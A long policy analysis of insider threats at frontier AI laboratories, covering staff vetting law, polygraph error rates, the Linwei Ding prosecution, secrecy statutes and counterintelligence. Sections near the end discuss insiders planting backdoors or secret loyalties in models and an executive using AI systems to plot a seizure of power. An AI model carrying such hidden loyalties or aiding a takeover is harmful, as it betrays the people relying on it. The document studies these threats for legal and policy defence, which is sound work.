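Eight months is a long time in the AI industry, longer than OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself before releasing it. Agencies shorten the wait by letting people start before their vetting is complete. About 80% of federal workers who go through vetting start after a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. For high-risk jobs, this preliminary step took about 24 days. A national AI project could do the same, but new recruits would then work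 on the models before their investigations were finished.

### What a private laboratory may not do or cannot see

The laboratories vet their staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which Anthropic said it had strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. In its filing before it went public, Anthropic states that people using false identities have applied to work there and that it expects more of them. The company evidently caught some of these applicants, but outsiders cannot tell how many it missed.

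Several laws limit such vetting. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take a lie detector test. It exempts government employers, and lets the federal government test employees of certain defence and intelligence contractors. A private company may request a test while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if it reasonably suspects the employee. A private laboratory could therefore ask an employee it suspected of theft to take a polygraph, but couldn't screen all its staff as a precaution.

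Discrimination law is a bigger obstacle, because the obvious shortcut in screening for foreign spies is to turn away foreigners. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle federal claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. The Act does not give people on temporary work visas this protection, but the Civil Rights Act forbids singling out applicants by national origin. A laboratory could in principle refuse to sponsor any work visas, but it could not refuse sponsorship only to Chinese applicants.

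Both statutes have exceptions for national security requirements imposed by the government. If an executive order or a federal contract requires citizenship for a job, the employer can require it too. Some of the legal limits on private vetting therefore apply only when companies act on their own initiative, and the government can lift those limits without taking over the labs.

California adds its own rules, which matter because most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters there. An employer may not ask about criminal history on an initial application. Under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), an employer that hires an outside firm to look into someone's character has to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report. A spy who read the report would learn what the investigators knew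 and where they had looked. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, who said that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

Finally, no employer can search the government's classified reporting to see whether an applicant's name appears in an intercepted message or a defector's account. Ordinary employers also have no general access to terrorist watchlists, visa files, border-crossing records or banks' reports of suspicious payments. This lack of access gives supporters of custody their strongest argument. Congress could amend the polygraph law or override parts of ICRAA, but it could hardly open intelligence files to every company that hires engineers. It could, however, let an agency search the files and give the company an answer.

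Employers can often see more of what staff do at work than the government can. Continuous vetting picks up an arrest or an unpaid debt, but not an engineer copying an unusual number of files last night. Just Security recommends that laboratories log what employees type into powerful internal models and what the models produce, since a model can generate sensitive information that was never in any file. Whoever runs the computers would control these logs, and under most arrangements short of outright government ownership, that would still be the company's staff.

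### Gladstone's recommendations and the foreign workforce

Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI want researchers to undergo much more than an ordinary security clearance. In the project they describe, investigators would ask in detail where a researcher's relatives live and where the researcher has travelled, and cross-check the answers. Security staff would monitor communications and might inspect personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris admit that this would slow research down and annoy the researchers. They expect many of the best researchers to put up with it because those researchers see their work as a calling, but this is a guess, and such people can easily find well-paid work elsewhere.

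Harris and Harris also think the existing Top Secret process is not good enough. National security professionals told them it was too slow and ignored a lot of available evidence: public posts, material on the dark web, analysis of phone numbers, foreign sources in their original language, and the advertising identifiers that can reveal where a phone has been. An expert on background checks added that officials may not know about a person's criminal record in one county if that person moves across the country. The professionals and the expert are anonymous, and Harris and Harris give no figures for how many more risky applicants the extra data would expose. But GAO's findings support the complaint about speed.

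Much of the missing evidence is public or for sale, so Gladstone is a poor source to cite for the claim that only governments can vet staff. Harris and Harris propose that private firms help produce a better check and that the government certify the result. An executive order would then tie access to the check and let laboratories hire and dismiss people based on it without fear of lawsuits. The order could probably invoke the federal exceptions for national security, but it is less clear that it would protect a laboratory from claims under state law.

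Vetting and monitoring are harder because many of the best researchers come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The laboratories don't publish their own figures. The share who could not get a clearance is smaller than 70%, since some have become citizens and others are Americans who studied overseas. China matters most to this problem. Among researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% earned their first degree there, up from 29% five years earlier.

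Only American citizens can hold a security clearance, but a Limited Access Authorization lets a foreigner with rare and necessary expertise see particular classified information. Harris and Harris want the government to expand these authorisations aggressively, and point out that the authorisations already help the national laboratories hire foreign talent. But an authorisation goes no higher than Secret and covers only information that the United States would be willing to release to the holder's own country. Investigators must also be able to check the last ten years of the person's life.

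These conditions might suit a Canadian who has worked in California for a decade, but they are close to useless for a Chinese citizen, because the project's whole purpose would be to keep its work from China. Issuing more authorisations under the present rules would not solve this, so the government would have to change the rules or do without those researchers, some of whom might then work for a rival.

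Just Security proposes matching the depth of vetting to the job. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, would face questions about travel, money and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to the SEAD-4 process, followed by continuous vetting. Nationality alone would not decide the outcome, a principle already found in one part of American arms-export law. The proposal is less blunt than measures such as the June 2026 order that briefly shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of two of the company's own models.

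A graded system works only if access is actually graded. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that, in his judgement, would have let any employee copy model weights off the company's servers undetected, and said that it went unfixed for months. While such a flaw exists, every employee belongs in the most sensitive tier, whatever their role. Grading access protects algorithmic secrets even less, because staff carry them in their heads.

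### How many spies screening catches

Spies are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good test. The National Academies calculated this effect in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that the Department of Energy requested after a spying scare at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The review uses the example of an agency that gives a polygraph to all 10,000 of its employees, 10 of whom are spies.

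It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90% of the time. The agency still has to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure, and the table gives the outcome for two possible cutoffs.

| Where the agency sets the bar | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
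|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most of the spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

If the agency sets the test's threshold to catch most of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. The agency would have to investigate or remove a sixth of its workforce, and would still employ two spies who had passed the test. If it sets the threshold to protect innocent employees, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

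The Academies' committee expected the polygraph to be less accurate than this in real screening. Most of the research behind its estimate tested people about a specific event, such as a mock theft, whereas an examiner screening employees must ask about vague possibilities. Subjects can also train themselves to beat the test. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees, although it accepted that fear of the test may deter some people and prompt others to confess. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow.

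The same error rates give a rough idea of what would happen in a secure AI project. Suppose it had 300 researchers, one of them a spy. A polygraph with a low threshold for suspicion would have an 80% chance of catching the spy, but would also flag about 48 of the other 299. The project would struggle if it lost those 48 researchers, or if they sat idle for months while investigators cleared them.

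A full background investigation should do better than a polygraph, because it draws on many independent kinds of evidence and the person being investigated can explain suspicious facts. Nobody can produce a similar table for investigations, because nobody knows how many spies have passed one, but the same arithmetic roughly applies. Thousands of researchers have family in China, and a small number of them may be working for Chinese intelligence, so a rule that flags everyone with a relative there will mostly flag innocent people. The government has more evidence than a company does for telling spies from innocent people, but its growing backlog of unresolved alerts suggests that it has too few people to review that evidence.

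### Which insiders vetting can catch

Vetting is most useful against a thief or spy who already has something to hide when hired, such as a false identity, a secret employer, large debts or a history of mishandling secrets. Government records add most in these cases, and less when someone joins honestly and changes later. Continuous vetting may detect money trouble that makes an employee open to a bribe, but it is unlikely to detect a threat to the employee's family or a sincere change of political belief.

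Security clearances can be a crude way to screen staff. The engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder at OpenAI is a Saudi national, so he could not have held an ordinary American clearance. A project that required one would have excluded him without anyone vetting him, along with many loyal colleagues.

How well vetting works against a saboteur depends on his motive. Vetters check for foreign agents in much the same way whether the agent means to steal a model or corrupt it. But an employee who turns on the company after a bad performance review may have a clean record, so vetting may not flag him. Technical controls, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to training code or data, are a better defence against him, and they work the same way in a company as in a government department.

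Vetting is least useful against a leader who wants power. None of the 13 clearance guidelines deals with ambition, and a founder who intends to dominate the world's most important technology could have clean finances and no contact with foreign agents. The government has some hold over such a person, because a company that does classified work must normally have a cleared chief executive, and officials can refuse or withdraw the clearance. But that only helps if they have grounds to suspect him. If the state took control, some of the people at the top would face no security vetting, because presidents and members of Congress do not need clearances and voters are supposed to screen them instead.

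Background checks will also cover less of the work as AI systems replace the human helpers whom an investigator could have interviewed.

### Government checks in private hands

The US government regulates staff vetting at nuclear power plants, though most of the plants are privately owned and staffed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each operator to check the identity, work history, credit and character of anyone who will have unescorted access. The operator also sends the person's fingerprints to the FBI through the commission for a criminal records check, arranges a psychological assessment, tests for drugs and alcohol, and trains supervisors to report odd behaviour. A company official then decides whether to grant access, and government inspectors check that the company follows the rules.

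Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, work under a similar arrangement, and many belong to universities or companies. Before scientists can handle the material, the FBI checks them against criminal, immigration and security databases, and the government's health or agriculture department decides whether to approve them. For the riskiest agents, the laboratory itself must also assess each scientist's suitability and keep reassessing it. Foreigners can be approved unless they are citizens of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism or are barred on other specific grounds. This makes the arrangement a more promising model for AI than the security clearance, because many AI researchers are foreigners.

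The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish the anthrax's source. If the FBI was right, the worst known insider attack with a pathogen in America came from a laboratory that the state owned, staffed and ran.

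*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how such arrangements might apply to AI. It compares American security regimes, giving their number as seven but listing eight: those for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, contractors with other sensitive defence information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. All the regimes apply mainly to organisations outside the government, and the payment-card industry sets its own rules.

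The regime for contractors with classified information is the most direct answer to the claim that only governments can vet staff. Private companies design secret weapons in their own buildings, under their own managers, with staff whom the government has investigated to the full Top Secret standard. A supporter of custody could fairly reply that these companies work to government orders, which already puts them partway towards custody. The nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories matter for this reason, because the state vets their staff even though they work on private business.

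Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to vet laboratory staff without owning the laboratory:

- It could extend security clearances to people in sensitive jobs, on the ground that their work is of national interest even without a federal contract. They would get the full investigation and continuous vetting, but only citizens would qualify.
- It could run selected parts of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, and share its findings without granting a clearance. The laboratory would decide what to do. This could cover foreigners, though DCSA would need new legal authority.
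- The laboratory could submit names, and an agency would search its databases and return a simple pass or fail.

The government has used the pass-or-fail method before. Chemical plants once had to screen workers against the terrorist watchlist, and the checks found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who were seeking access to the plants. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. Dockworkers and others who need access to secure areas of ports still go through a comparable check.

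These precedents are better evidence about ownership than about catching spies. A watchlist search can find a known terrorist but is unlikely to find a physicist with a clean record whom a foreign service recruited last year. For AI, the state would need to provide something closer to its full investigation, with the added cost and delay. Mitch and colleagues list the drawbacks: fewer foreign recruits, conflicts with employment law, a burden on an agency that already has a backlog, and the collection of a great deal of private information. The backlog may be the least serious of these, because if the leading laboratories put forward 10,000 people in total, they would add about 1% to the number of contractor employees in continuous vetting. The new cases would still join a slow queue unless the government gave them priority.

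Splitting the job between the state and another organisation also creates a delay between finding a problem and acting on it. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that the Transportation Security Administration failed to enforce its own screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. At an AI laboratory, a delay of a few hours could be enough for someone to copy the weights. Custody could shorten the delay by putting the investigator and the person who controls access under one command. A rule requiring the laboratory to suspend access as soon as the government raises an alarm could also shorten it.

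### The offer of help in NSPM-11

In June 2026 the president offered AI laboratories help that could include vetting their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly. But one paragraph gives the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, research, better protection for data centres, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

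That phrase is all the memorandum has on the subject. It does not specify who would do the vetting, how deep it would go, whether it would cover foreign staff, who would pay, or what a laboratory would have to do with a bad result. The officials can satisfy the order without vetting anyone, because "may include" leaves the choice to them. A laboratory can also decline to take part, and the memorandum creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The phrase is still significant because an administration hostile to heavy regulation accepted that the state might check the staff of private AI companies.

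Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive intelligence and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. This would ease the conflict with ICRAA, because the company would have no secret report to disclose, but it would be less fair to the employee. A contractor's employee who is denied a clearance normally gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing. An engineer whose laboratory turns her away because of a one-line recommendation might never learn that a database had matched her to somebody else's record.

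The outcome of the offer is unclear. The 120 days ran out at the start of October 2026, and neither the government nor the laboratories appear to have announced a vetting programme. In late November, Constantin described the companies' defences and gave as examples their own vetting and the former intelligence officers they employed.

Even if the programme worked, the firms that most need help could refuse it. For this reason, Mitch and colleagues judged a year earlier that voluntary cooperation of this kind would bring the least security of the four approaches they compared. They expected the most from security standards that Congress makes compulsory for every developer of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties. Congress has already done something similar for anthrax without taking over the institutions that hold it. A private university that wants to keep the bacterium must let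 the FBI check its scientists.

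## Criminal penalties for insiders

Only a government can imprison an insider for betrayal, as supporters of state custody say, but it can do so without being the insider's employer. The FBI arrested the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, and federal prosecutors regularly charge people who steal from private companies. State custody would help here only if it added something to existing law, such as new offences, longer sentences or an easier burden of proof.

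### The law that already covers laboratory staff

Prosecutors would rely mainly on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term per count, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The person knowingly took, copied, altered or received a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for it | 15 years |
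| Theft of trade secrets | The person knowingly did the same for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that it would injure the owner | 10 years |
| Computer fraud (obtaining information) | The person intentionally entered a computer, or part of one, that was off limits, and obtained information | 5 years if the motive was profit or the information was worth over $5,000; otherwise usually 1 year |
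| Computer fraud (damage) | The person knowingly sent code or commands and so intentionally damaged a system or its data without authorisation | 10 years if the harm was serious |
| Export-control violation | The person wilfully sent controlled technology abroad, or showed it to a foreign national, without the required licence | 20 years |

The first two offences differ mainly in who benefits. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) covers theft for a foreign state and also sets a fine of up to $5 million for individuals. For the commercial offence, the thief must know that the theft will harm the owner and benefit someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

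A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished model weights easily fit this definition, but if a laboratory's security was so careless that any employee could have copied them, the defence can argue that the steps were not reasonable. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect in court because the law covers specific secrets but not the general skill that an engineer takes to the next job, and the two are often hard to tell apart.

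The computer-crime statute is of limited use against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search for work. The Supreme Court ruled that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not computer fraud. By the same reasoning, an engineer with permission to read model weights does not commit computer fraud by reading them for a rival, although he may well be stealing a trade secret.

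Sabotage is different, because the damage offence depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, who ran a software company's computer systems and deleted hundreds of backup files before he quit. Thomas argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court held that nobody had authorised those deletions. An engineer who planted a backdoor in a model without his employer's knowledge would probably lose on the same ground.

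Export law carries the longest prison sentence in the table but may not cover model weights. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the largest models. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Without such a rule, prosecutors need another export control that covers what the insider took, such as the one on technology for making advanced chips.

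### The case of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine for training models. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

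While still at Google, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up by June 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China, and he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent scheme in Shanghai. That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned.

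To hide what he was doing, Ding had a former intern swipe his badge for him and lied to an investigator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Google alerted the FBI only after the uploads had gone on for about a year. Prosecutors said Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, 2024. Agents searched his home the day before. At trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone, The Wire China reported.

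A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and in February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute requires only that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts.

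On August 20, 2026, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors said the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. Chhabria did not think a reasonable jury could infer from this that Ding had the same intention during the theft. The December download came after those contacts, but prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

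On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) instead puts the fine at $25,000.

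Even without the espionage counts, the judge could have given Ding a far longer sentence under current law, because each remaining count allowed ten years. Other sentences for trade-secret theft have also been well below the maximum. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car files from Google, got 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for taking more than 3,600 files from a private company, including some on detecting missile launches, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. His sentence suggests that judges can treat theft from a company as a matter of national security when the technology obviously affects it.

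Ding is appealing. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five entities that MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* calls his business network. Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies them as his company, Zhisuan, and a Chinese start-up investor with three related entities. Americans may no longer make significant investments in them. The government first used this power in February 2026, and Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents it as a way to act against thieves and beneficiaries whom American courts cannot reach.

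### What government secrecy law adds

Prosecutors would have had an easier case if Ding had taken the same files from a secret government project. The Espionage Act of 1917 protects information "relating to the national defense". Anyone who holds such a document without authority and wilfully keeps it, or who passes it to someone not entitled to it, faces up to ten years in prison per count. Giving defence information to a foreign government, with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help the foreign country, can bring life imprisonment and in some circumstances death.

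Prosecutors can convict someone of keeping defence documents without proving commercial value, injury to an owner or a foreign beneficiary. Harold Martin, a contractor at the National Security Agency, took secret files home for two decades. Prosecutors never showed that he had passed any of them on. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced in 2019 to nine years in prison. The comparison with Ding is loose, because Martin took much more over a much longer period. The maximum for Martin's offence was ten years, the same as for one count of trade-secret theft, so secrecy law mainly changes how much prosecutors have to prove and how seriously judges treat the offence.

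Further offences apply only to formally classified information. An official or contractor who removes classified documents without authority, intending to keep them in an unauthorised place, faces up to five years in prison. A person who discloses classified information about codes or intercepted communications faces up to ten years, as does an official who passes classified information to a foreign government's agent.

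Custody matters here because the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Courts have also tended to read the Espionage Act as protecting information that the government keeps closely held. A private laboratory's weights do not clearly meet either test, but they probably would if the laboratory worked as a contractor under government command.

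Secrecy can also get in the way of a prosecution. In 1950 the FBI identified Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, as a Soviet source. The government never charged him, partly because its evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that it did not want to reveal in court. A 1980 law that lets judges replace secret evidence with summaries has eased this problem but not removed it. Secrecy law can also make staff afraid to report wrongdoing.

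### Restricted Data, and an equivalent for model weights

The secrecy rules in the US Atomic Energy Act bind even people who have never worked for the government. The Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to mark it first.

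The main offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has the data "lawfully or unlawfully". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can bring life in prison. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would do so, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data* (2024). Under the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, a buyer with the same intent can also face life in prison. Tampering with the data is a separate offence that can carry the same sentence.

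Congress could pass a similar law for model weights and leave the laboratories in private hands. Private companies that enrich uranium already hold Restricted Data in their own plants. The law could make it a crime to copy the weights of the most capable models outside approved systems, or to hold a stolen copy, regardless of motive. It could also criminalise tampering and reserve the longest sentences for people who help a foreign state. Under such a law, if Ding had taken weights, his intentions towards China would have affected only the length of his sentence.

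A law setting these criminal penalties would be difficult but possible to draft. A threshold based on computing power would soon be out of date. The law would also need an exception for developers who choose to publish their model weights.

Methods would be much harder to cover than weights, because a university researcher could easily discover a laboratory's secret training method independently and want to publish it, while nobody would recreate a particular set of weights by accident. The government faced this problem in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article, based on unclassified sources, on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after another paper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional. State custody would not solve this problem either, since the government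 cannot swear every outside researcher to secrecy.

### The executive who has permission

Most of these laws punish people who act without authorisation, so they are hard to apply to the person who grants it. An engineer who secretly trains a model to serve a foreign government may be guilty of economic espionage even if he copies nothing, because the statute also covers anyone who "alters" a trade secret. He may also be guilty of damaging a computer system. If a chief executive orders the same training to make the model serve him, it is harder to call the act unauthorised, because he decides what the company trains. Prosecutors could argue that he had no authority to deceive his own board, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

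Fraud law covers part of the gap. A company that sells a model to the army as trustworthy while hiding its real loyalty is probably committing wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The Supreme Court made such cases easier to prosecute in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), when it held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the customer loses no money. But the crime would be the sale, so an executive who trained such a model and used it only inside the company might break no criminal law. Since 2010 the Supreme Court has limited the crime of depriving others of one's "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks. Shareholders who found out could sue the executive for breach of duty.

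Congress has also made it a crime to produce defective defence material, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove intent to obstruct the national defence. A plotter who hoped to command the armed forces could argue that he lacked this intent because he wanted their equipment to work well.

An executive who uses an unreleased model to gain private power commits a crime if he has it carry out hacking, bribery or fraud, but not if he asks it for a plan to win over senators or to ruin a rival company lawfully. The offence closest to plotting a coup is seditious conspiracy, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison and requires "two or more persons" who agree to use force. An AI system is not legally a person, so an executive who plotted only with AI systems would have no co-conspirator.

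A government project would close some of this gap. A project director who trained a secret loyalty into a model against orders could face charges of damaging a government computer, converting government property and lying to federal officials. Unlike a founder who controls his own board, he would have superiors who had not authorised his actions. The problem would remain at the top of government, however, because in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts.

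Congress could instead make it a crime to train or deploy an AI system that secretly serves someone's interests against those of the people relying on it. The law could apply to both executives and officials. It would need careful limits, because it could otherwise cover a chatbot that quietly recommends its maker's products. Someone would still have to detect the hidden loyalty, which is hard for the reasons Banerjee and Aarne give.

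### Whom the penalties deter

In the simplest model of deterrence, a thief compares the gain with the expected punishment, which is the chance of being punished multiplied by the severity of the sentence. As an illustration, suppose an engineer values each year of freedom at $1 million, and a buyer offers them $3 million for a model's weights.

| Situation | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Expected cost | Does it outweigh $3 million? |
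|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence like Ding's | 50% | 1 year ($1 million) | $0.5 million | No |
| Sentence like Martin's | 50% | 9 years ($9 million) | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Sentence like Martin's, weak monitoring | 10% | 9 years ($9 million) | $0.9 million | No |
| Sentence like Martin's, thief plans to flee first | 5% | 9 years ($9 million) | $0.45 million | No |

Longer prison sentences help only if the laboratory catches people, and criminologists have generally found that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. The table also leaves out what a well-paid engineer would lose besides his freedom if he were caught. If he would also lose a career worth another $5 million, the expected cost in the first row rises to $3 million, the same as the offer.

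The threat of prison does not deter some insiders. Fuchs and Hall spied out of conviction, and an engineer whose family is under threat in another country has more to fear from that threat than from an American prison.

A thief who is abroad when the theft is discovered can avoid most of the penalty. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so the length of the sentence would hardly have mattered if Ding had caught his flight. Government secrecy law has the same weakness. Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave NSA documents to journalists, under the Espionage Act in 2013, but he was already abroad and has lived in Russia ever since.

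The calculation changes again for a leader who wants to seize power, because he faces punishment only if he fails. If he succeeds, he will control the prosecutors and perhaps the courts. Let *q* be his chance of success, *V* the value he puts on power, and *L* the loss he would suffer from punishment. Even if every failed plot ended in prison, he would expect to gain whenever

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *L*.

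If an insider has a one-in-ten chance of success, the law deters him only if he values power less than nine times as much as he fears punishment. At one in three, the threshold falls to two times. The state cannot make the penalty, *L*, much worse than life imprisonment, while a more capable AI system could keep raising the chance of success, *q*. He might also hope for mercy if he failed. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence.

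The threat of prison deters the people a leader would need to help him more than it deters the leader, because they would share the risk and get only a small part of the power. That protection weakens as AI systems take over the helpers' work.

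## Counterintelligence against foreign recruitment

Counterintelligence is the work of finding, misleading and stopping foreign spies and the insiders they recruit. It might stop an insider whom the threat of prison does not deter. Supporters of state custody are right that a company cannot legally do most of this work, but it is much less clear that a government has to hold the models to do it.

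### How a foreign service recruits an insider

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal a laboratory's unpublished methods. Seven work through people: bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a spy in a job, pressuring the organisation itself, approaching former employees, and elicitation (drawing out secrets in conversation). The study extends RAND's 2024 work on model weights and draws on 20 specialists, who consistently treated human spying as the most urgent threat.

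Elicitation can draw secrets out of a loyal researcher. For example, a friendly stranger at a conference might describe a training method slightly wrongly so that the researcher corrects him. The researcher has no guilty secret for a vetting officer to find and may never learn what happened.

Coercion is at the other extreme. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China starts with small punishments for relatives at home, such as blocking a promotion or medical care. It can then seize property, imprison relatives or intimidate the target on American soil. One former security executive described a power cut that took a Berkeley student dormitory offline. He said its Chinese students panicked because they had to check in at set times and feared that missing a check-in could stop a mother from getting her insulin. The story is third-hand and the source is anonymous, so it is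 weak evidence of how common such control is. The method is plausible, though, and an employer in San Francisco can do nothing to protect an employee's relatives in China from it.

### What a state can do that a company cannot

A laboratory may monitor its own computers, but it commits a crime if it taps an employee's private phone. The FBI can tap it lawfully if a special court finds probable cause that the employee is an agent of a foreign power. American agencies can also intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications abroad.

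A state can recruit spies inside a foreign intelligence service. In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on how the Soviet Union stole Western technology. They included a list of officers who did it, which no Western company could have compiled through internal monitoring.

The third method is the double agent, who pretends to work for the foreign service while helping the other side. In 2017 the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun and his associates paid an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines, to lecture at a Chinese university. The FBI found out and approached GE, which remained a private company throughout the case. The engineer agreed to keep writing to Xu, sent him a document that GE had approved, and arranged a meeting in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. An American judge later sentenced Xu to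 20 years in prison.

Finally, a state can choose when to warn a target and when to make an arrest. In December 2015 Twitter confronted an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, over his access to users' accounts and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. Prosecutors later charged him with spying for the Saudi government, but he has never stood trial.

State counterintelligence also fails. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both betrayed American sources inside the KGB, and China dismantled much of the CIA's network on its territory between about 2010 and 2012. An agency that loses its sources in a foreign service may know little more than the laboratory does about whom that service has recruited.

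### From first contact to discovery

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants an American laboratory's unpublished training method. One of its officers, posing as a consultant to investors, writes to Tomas, an engineer there who thinks the laboratory has passed him over for promotion. The officer pays him $2,000 for an hour's conversation about the industry. Tomas reveals no secrets and enjoys being asked.

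After more calls, the officer and Tomas spend a weekend in Lisbon, where the officer offers him $50,000 to explain the method and mentions that Tomas's employer would probably fire him over the earlier payments. Tomas explains it from memory. The laboratory's monitoring software flags nothing, because he has only opened files he needed for his job.

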